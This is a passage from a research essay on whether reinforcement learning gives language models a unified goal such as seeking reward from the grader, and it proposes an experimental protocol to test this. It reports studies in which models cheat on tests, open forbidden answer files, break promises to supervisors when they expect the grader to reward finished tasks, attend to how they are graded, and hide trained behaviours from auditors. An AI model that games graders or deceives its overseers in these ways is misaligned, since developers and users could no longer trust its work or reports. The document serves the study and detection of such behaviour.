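Abel and Ho's second property suggests that if a persona includes a goal, the model's behaviour should change when it learns something new about how to reach the outcome. Suppose a researcher adds a hostile persona to a model on the delivery tasks and states in the prompt that a courteously worded contract would bankrupt the smaller firm while a rudely worded one would not harm it. A model with the goal of hurting the firm should choose the courteous contract, while one that only adopts a hostile manner would tend to choose the rude one. Nadaf's judge couldn't detect this difference because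 it rated harmful answers, and both models would produce them.

Some evidence suggests that RL can make a model pay more attention to its grader without giving it a hostile persona. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that during capabilities training of OpenAI's o3, the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded or overseen, whether in alignment tests, capability tests or games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a passage reporting that the researchers found no misaligned persona in that run and that successful reward hacking remained rare. Concern with the grader is therefore a separate candidate for what tasks have in common.

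### The strongest candidate: reward from the grader

Every task in an RL suite has a grader, so a model can score well on all of them by doing what the grader rewards. If RL produces a unified goal, the most obvious candidate is "obtain reward from the grader". It is hard to distinguish from the goal of doing what the developers intended, because both goals lead to the same behaviour wherever the grader scores correctly.

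Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs, much as psychologists move the rat's water. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature of code and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If $r_f$ is the rate at which a copy's code has feature $f$ rather than its opposite, then

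$$\text{grader gap} = r_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - r_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why the documents need a second authority. If they said only that graders like a feature, a model might use that feature because it assumes users like it too, or because the documents brought it to mind.

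Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader gap tended to grow during RL. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, with no grader involved. So RL had not simply made the model more obedient to whatever it read.

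They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

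This is close to the evidence a goal realist would want. RL had never rewarded these checkpoints for following the invented preferences, so the model can't have learned a separate habit for each. Its behaviour changed to match a new belief about the grader's preferences across different choices, while its skills seemed intact. The method also gave the right answer in a test where the researchers already knew it. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to defer to the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and each copy showed a large gap in favour of its trained authority on short Python tasks.

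Part of the growth may reflect stronger beliefs rather than a stronger desire, because RL could have made the late checkpoint better at absorbing documents about graders in particular. The trend also varied across evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do only in some contexts. For example, a model might pursue reward in coding environments that resemble its training and something else in ordinary conversation. Their measure also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

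It is also unclear what the target would be. In transcripts published by OpenAI, the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. All three words might reflect a single representation, or several loosely connected ideas about being assessed.

The study measured only behaviour, so the next step is to combine it with a checkpoint diff. If the shared latents represent what the grader rewards, returning them to their base-model values should shrink the grader gap on every evaluation while the code still runs. If they represent a skill, the code should get worse and the gap might not shrink at all.

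The results are also a reason to change the delivery suite. The flawed-grader test proposed earlier describes the grader's mistake in the prompt, and Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognise statements like this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Instilling the belief about the grader's mistake through documents instead makes models less likely to recognise the test.

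### A goal or a common tactic?

Several studies from late 2026 found that cheating, or an internal direction linked to it, carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B by RL on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt told the model not to open a file containing the target. Within ten updates, the model was opening the file in every attempt. The researchers then gave it chess puzzles, on which it had received no RL, with the solution in another forbidden file. The trained model opened this file in 99% of attempts, compared with 30% for the original model.

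They also repeated the Countdown training with a lower reward whenever an internal direction for cheating was strongly active. These models opened the chess file in at most 0.4% of attempts and honestly solved 48–71% of the puzzles, compared with 26% for the original model. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect during Countdown training.

A goal of getting reward would explain why cheating spread to chess, but so would a simple tactic of opening the forbidden file that contains the answer. The tactic works in both tasks because they offer almost the same opportunity to cheat. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because penalising anything that reliably accompanies cheating would discourage cheating, whether or not it was the cause. A better test would use documents like those of Højmark and colleagues to teach the model that such files usually contain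 wrong answers. A model that has the goal of getting reward should then stop opening them, while a model with a fixed tactic should keep opening them. Another test would offer a completely different way to cheat, such as editing the record of the score.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They calculated a direction for cheating as the average difference in activations between passages where the model planned to cheat and passages where it declined to. Pushing the model away from cheating along this direction cut its cheating rate from 27% to between 0% and 3%, depending on the strength of the push, and it still solved about as many ordinary problems. Pushing along the same direction also cut cheating on reward-hacking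 tasks in ordinary language, from 42% to 28%, but this took a push of 24 units, compared with 2 to 8 for code.

The direction clearly matters outside programming, but two other findings suggest that it represents trickery and not a desire for reward. "Trick", "disguise" and "disguised" are among the five words it most promotes. The researchers also had the model write short stories in which the main character has to answer an awkward question. Pushing the model along the direction towards cheating made the characters lie more often, and pushing it the other way made them lie somewhat less. A character's lie earns the model no reward, so a goal of getting reward wouldn't explain the effect, but a general concept or trait of deceit would. The full results include no comparison with a random direction of the same size. The researchers also studied a finished model, so it's unknown whether RL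 created the direction or strengthened it.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned through RL transfer "in structured but limited ways", which also points towards tactics. A model with the single goal of getting reward should use any exploit it can recognise and carry out, while a tactic should transfer only to tasks where the same trick works. Beigi and colleagues found that cheating spread between coding and flattery, which is harder to explain by one trick, though a general habit of taking shortcuts could still account for it.

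The best evidence of more than a tactic comes from grader-gap tests on models that already cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this version had an average grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Choosing a loop style isn't cheating, so a trick for passing tests wouldn't cause this difference. Training the model to exploit graders seems to have made it aim more strongly to satisfy them. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained in a similar way changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned the cheating less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat through a narrow heuristic, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader.

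### Can anyone measure a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goal-directedness has no objective measure also applies to these tests. Besides the ambiguity between narrow and broad descriptions of a goal, they raise two problems with looking for goals inside a model. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. Second, a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse looking for cheese may represent only that it's looking for something yellow.

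To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to predict each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

The redirection test avoids much of this because its criterion is behavioural. The researcher names two outcomes and a set of tasks in advance, edits the model, and counts how often it competently brings about each outcome. Researchers don't have to agree on a definition of a goal or assume that two models store goals in the same way. If the model implemented a goal in several ways, editing one of them would only partly redirect it, as happened with the maze network. The weights experiment is also less worrying for checkpoints that start from the same base model, since they inherit most of their internal directions from it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness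 can be useful practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

Their point about descriptions still limits what a successful test can show, because an edit that works on every delivery task can't show whether the original goal was "help the smaller firm" or "help the weaker party". Abel and Ho make a related point about numerical goals, which is that two utility functions that rank all outcomes in the same order mean the same thing, even if their numbers differ. Behaviour on a set of tasks therefore can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same choices on all of them.

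A failed test is harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research suggesting that mice represent their progress through a familiar task and can reach the goal without explicitly representing it. A model that worked this way could pursue the same outcome on every task, but a researcher would find no goal representation to replace.

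## How would a complete experiment be run and its result read?

If a redirection test fails, the model may have no shared goal, or it may have one that the method cannot find. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations only if they have already tried the method on models whose goals they know. This protocol therefore tests the method on such models before the main experiment.

### The protocol

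The base model is the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before instruction training, because a diff that started from a later checkpoint would miss any goal that instruction training had already produced. The training data, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is public, so researchers can check whether the model has seen similar problems. Random rewards also did little to improve earlier OLMo models, unlike Qwen models.

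The training tasks are the eight delivery tasks. Four more tasks stay out of training:

- one arithmetic decision from a data table, a combination missing from the grid
- a choice of contract during a phone conversation, which is a new format
- a street closure that depends on a regulation, which needs a new skill
- a budget to divide between a small school and a large one

The experiment then has seven steps.

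1. Before any training, the researchers write down the candidate goals, the sharing measure, and the results that would count for and against each explanation.
2. They train three copies on task 1 and test whether scores rise more on task 4 than on task 8. If not, they stop or redesign the tasks.
3. They try the whole analysis on models with planted goals, rules and formats.
4. They train the remaining copies and controls and save each run at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its final gain in reward. A random-reward run has no meaningful gain, so they save it after the same numbers of steps as the run it controls for.
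5. They train one BatchTopK dictionary on activations from all the runs, and repeat this with five seeds.
6. They calculate the sharing measure.
7. They ablate and redirect the joint models on new prompts and on the four held-out tasks.

The sharing measure is the correlation between the differences $D_1$ (task 1 minus task 5) and $D_2$ (task 4 minus task 8) across all latents except those with the ten largest changes. The same calculation on random-reward runs gives the floor, and the correlation between $D_1$ computed from two sets of seeds gives the ceiling.

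| Runs | Number |
|---|---|
| RL on each of the eight tasks | 8 × 3 seeds = 24 |
| Random reward on each task's prompts | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Reward for format only, tasks 1 and 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, tasks 1 and 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Benign twins of tasks 1 and 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Joint runs, one on tasks 1 and 4 and one on tasks 5 and 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Total | 72 |

The six joint models are the ones whose goals are in question. The other runs mainly supply candidate latents and baselines.

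### What it would cost

The compute reported for a single RL run varies widely. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on 5,000 prompts in 2.6 to 3.4 hours on eight GPUs, or 21 to 27 GPU-hours. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4B run took about 175 GPU-hours and an 8B run about 307. A reasonable estimate for a 7B model is therefore 40 to 300 GPU-hours. The lower figure comes from scaling up the 21 to 27 GPU-hour runs by model size.

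Calibration adds six RL runs, for a total of 78. (Rejection fine-tuning should take less compute than RL, but this estimate treats them as equal.) Training would take roughly 3,100 to 23,400 GPU-hours, or between 16 days and four months on eight GPUs. The lower figure is probably too low, since half the tasks have episodes of 20 decisions.

The dictionaries add little compute. Six crosscoders for the most important comparisons would take about 500 GPU-hours at the rate Bayazit and colleagues reported, if compute grows with model size.

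### What three seeds can detect

Three seeds are enough only for large effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the standard formula for the number of seeds $n$ needed on each side of a comparison:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between independent runs with different seeds, not between checkpoints of one run. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection, $n$ is about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. With the variation measured in that work, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 100.

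With three seeds, the smallest detectable difference is about $2.3\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. This was mostly one to three points in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), though 6.9 in one case on code, and 0.7 to 1.0 points in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for a 7B model trained by RL on code. The smallest detectable difference would therefore usually be about 2 to 7 points, but about 16 if seeds varied as much as in that one case. The experiment should easily detect a successful redirection, which should move choices by tens of points, but not a small difference in transfer.

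The error bars that papers usually report won't show this problem because they reflect only the choice of test questions. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds, the variation from training was roughly twice the variation from the choice of questions.

### Models whose answer is known

Researchers call a model that they have deliberately trained to show some behaviour a model organism. The calibration proposed here needs three kinds, each in pairs so that the researchers can try to redirect one member towards the behaviour of the other:

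- *One objective.* The model favours the smaller firm on every kind of prompt in the suite, and its twin favours the larger firm.
- *Separate rules.* The model follows an unrelated cue in each kind of prompt, such as the shortest contract or the street nearest the river, and its twin follows other cues.
- *Shared format.* The model opens every decision with the same fixed line but chooses as the base model would, and its twin uses a different line.

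The cues and the firms' interests should vary independently in training, so that a model with separate rules can't learn to favour a firm and a model with one objective can't learn the cues. The researchers then compare the two models on prompts where the cue and the objective lead to the same choice. The models behave alike on these prompts, so only their internals should differ.

Training a behaviour into a model doesn't guarantee which mechanism will produce it. A model trained to favour the smaller firm on six kinds of prompt could learn six separate ways of doing so. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow known decision rules, but they don't claim that the models store these rules as explicit decision trees.

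A partial remedy is to add a pair of models that never practise the tasks. The researchers would fine-tune one only on documents stating that the model favours the smaller firm, and the other only on documents stating that it favours the larger. If either model then favours the size of firm named in its documents on every task, it can't have learned a separate habit for each task, so it must be applying something general.

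The method of planting also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how strongly models with the same quirk showed it. Even so, the training method strongly affected how easily researchers could detect a quirk. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models, but only 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The order of the training data made little difference, though they tested this on only one quirk, which was hard to detect anyway.

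It therefore seems better to vary the training method than the seed, planting each kind of pair in three ways: RL, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and imitation of a DPO-trained teacher from another model family. That gives nine pairs, or 18 models, plus six teachers and the two document-trained models. Only six of these 26 runs use RL.

Someone who doesn't know which pair is which should then run the analysis and label each of the nine pairs. A reasonable pass mark is at least eight correct labels, with no shared-format pair labelled as having one objective. Random guessing would get eight or more right about once in a thousand attempts.

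### Why planted models may be too easy

Passing this test would not prove that the method works on ordinary RL models, because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms. They ran each one and the model it was fine-tuned from on ordinary web text, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the training, the difference often revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words like "culinary".

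They then gave this information to an AI agent that could also question the models. With at most five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad chat training left little or no such trace.

On the delivery tasks, a trace of this kind could be mistaken for a unified goal. If fine-tuning made a latent for small businesses fire on all text, that latent would appear on every task and be counted as shared. Researchers can check for this by measuring the shared latents on unrelated web text. If a latent has strengthened as much there as on the delivery prompts, it is probably part of the trace.

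Advice on making planted models more realistic conflicts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated data and compared the activation oracle's accuracy in eight cases. Accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning and advise against adding chat data arbitrarily. They also suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

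$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

Clumsy planting can make detection harder as well as easier. In one set of 19 model organisms, a simple tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The researchers should therefore check that planted models still chat and reason normally, and interpret a failed detection in a damaged model cautiously.

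### What must the dictionary add?

The protocol relies on a sparse dictionary, and recent tests give reason to doubt it is worth the trouble. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse dictionaries brought little benefit overall. In *Pando*, they gave no reliable help in predicting a model's decisions, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they helped so little.

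*AuditBench* and *Pando* used dictionaries released earlier for the original models, so these may have had no latents for what fine-tuning added. A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned models could do better, judging by Kassem and colleagues' results on their planted models.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and used two methods to look for systematic differences. In the simple method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the researchers grouped and summarised the descriptions. In the other, a third model with a sparse dictionary read both sets of answers, and the researchers picked the dictionary's latents that fired more often on one set than on the other. A judge then tested each proposed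 difference on 500 new prompts.

The methods did about equally well on accuracy and on how frequent and interesting the differences were. The simple method gave more abstract descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used more tables, while the dictionary method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the simple method detected that a model's answers averaged 68 tokens after training on risky financial advice, down from 496 before.

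Neither method looked inside the models, so this result doesn't show that doing so is useless. The dictionary was applied to the models' answers, not to their own activations. But both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers. Internal methods can add to such methods by finding what is present in the model but absent from the available text.

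To test for that during calibration, the researchers can give a language model the answers from each planted pair and ask it to label them too. It should recognise the shared-format pairs easily, but on prompts where one objective and separate rules lead to the same choice, it should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If it does better, the planted models' answers differ visibly, and success with the dictionary would prove little.

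In the main experiment, the language model should read the joint models' answers on the training tasks and predict those models' choices on the held-out tasks. The latents are worth using only if they improve on those predictions or let the researchers change the choices.

### Turning results into odds

How much a result should count depends on how likely it is under each hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that raw overlap between tasks has a 90% chance of appearing under a unified goal and an 80% chance under a shared format. Seeing it multiplies the odds of a unified goal against a shared format by $0.9/0.8 \approx 1.1$, which barely changes them. If a competent redirection on every held-out task has a 60% chance under a unified goal and a 5% chance under a shared format, seeing it multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.05 = 12$.

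Training runs that share neither prompts nor rewards can improve the same skill almost equally, so a diff might well show heavy overlap between them. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with an answer checker, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 24.4 points. When they instead trained it on chat prompts graded by a model of human preferences, the score rose by 23.8 points. The correlation between $D_1$ and $D_2$ should discriminate better than raw overlap because it cancels most of what a format contributes.

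Multiplying the two ratios gives 13.5, which would turn even odds into a probability of 93%. That is legitimate only if the results are independent under each explanation. In other words, once we assume that the model has a unified goal, or assume that it has only a shared format, learning about the overlap must not change the chance of a successful redirection. The rule that always holds is

$$\frac{P(O,R \mid U)}{P(O,R \mid F)} = \frac{P(O \mid U)}{P(O \mid F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid O,U)}{P(R \mid O,F)}$$

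where $O$ is overlap, $R$ is redirection, $U$ is a unified goal and $F$ is a shared format. The last ratio counts only models that showed overlap.

Independence is doubtful here because the edit acts on the shared latents. If redirection can succeed only where there is overlap, its probability among overlapping models is $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ under a unified goal and $0.05/0.8 \approx 0.06$ under a shared format. The last ratio is then 10.7, and the product is 12. The overlap adds no evidence in this case because successful redirection already implies it.

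Choosing latents and testing the edit on the same prompts would be a more serious problem, so the protocol selects latents from the single-task runs and tests the edit in the joint models on new prompts and tasks.

The likelihoods should come from the calibration, which limits how extreme they can be. Suppose the edit redirects all four one-objective pairs, including the document-trained pair, and none of the six others. Laplace's rule, a standard cautious estimate, adds one success and one failure to each count. This gives a 5/6 chance of success with a unified goal and a 1/8 chance without one, a ratio of about 7. Lowering the second estimate to 5% would take 18 pairs without a unified goal and no false successes among them. Ordinary RL models probably carry fainter traces of a unified goal than models with planted goals, so the true chance of success with a unified goal may also be lower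 than 5/6.

Each ratio compares only two explanations. A shared skill might pass the redirection test more often than a shared format, for example if the edit made the model confuse the two firms. If a shared skill passed 20% of the time, the ratio against it would be 3 instead of 12.

### From patterns to conclusions

The table lists the conclusions the main patterns would support if the calibration succeeded. "Sharing" means the correlation between $D_1$ and $D_2$, except in the shared-format row, where it means raw overlap.

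| Sharing | Ablating the shared latents | Redirection | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the floor | Weakens the preference on every task | Competent on all training and held-out tasks | Strong support for a unified goal, at least as broad as the held-out tasks |
| Well above the floor | Weakens the preference on every task | Competent on training tasks only | A goal limited to familiar situations, or several heuristics with a common part |
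| Well above the floor | Choices become random | Choices become random | A shared skill |
| Raw overlap only | Layout breaks down; choices stay the same | Layout changes; choices stay the same | A shared format |
| Well above the floor | Weakens the preference and some skills | Partial and clumsy | A messy mixture of goal and skill |
| Well above the floor | Weakens the preference | Competent, but the model now misidentifies the smaller firm | A changed belief, so no verdict about the goal |
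| High only among tasks with the same format or skill | Harms only that group | Works only within that group | Several mechanisms, each wider than one task |
| At the floor, with good power | Each task's own latents matter only to that task | Works on one task at a time | Separate heuristics |
| At the floor | Little effect | Works when the edit uses whole activations instead of latents | The dictionary has missed the relevant change |
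| Floor and ceiling too close to tell apart | Uncertain | Uncertain | No conclusion; more seeds or tasks needed |

A failed redirection is weaker evidence than a successful one. With the probabilities above, a failure multiplies the odds of a unified goal relative to a shared format by $0.4/0.95 \approx 0.42$. If the method would detect a unified goal only 20% of the time, the factor is $0.8/0.95 \approx 0.84$, and the odds barely change.

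Researchers should therefore not describe a non-significant difference as no difference. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, ordinary crosscoders raised the base model's tool score by 8.9 points and partitioned ones raised it by 6.1. The p-value for the difference was 0.12. The paper calls the comparison underpowered and makes no claim either way.

To measure how weak a goal the method can detect, the researchers merge a planted one-objective model's weights with the base model's, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to move it towards the base model. At each value, they record how often the model favours the smaller firm and whether the analysis still finds the goal. If the analysis stops finding it once the model favours the smaller firm in fewer than 70% of its decisions, a null result on an RL model with a 60% preference would be uninformative. A null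 result on a model with a 90% preference would count against a unified goal, but this evidence would be weaker if the planted models' traces made their goal easier to find.
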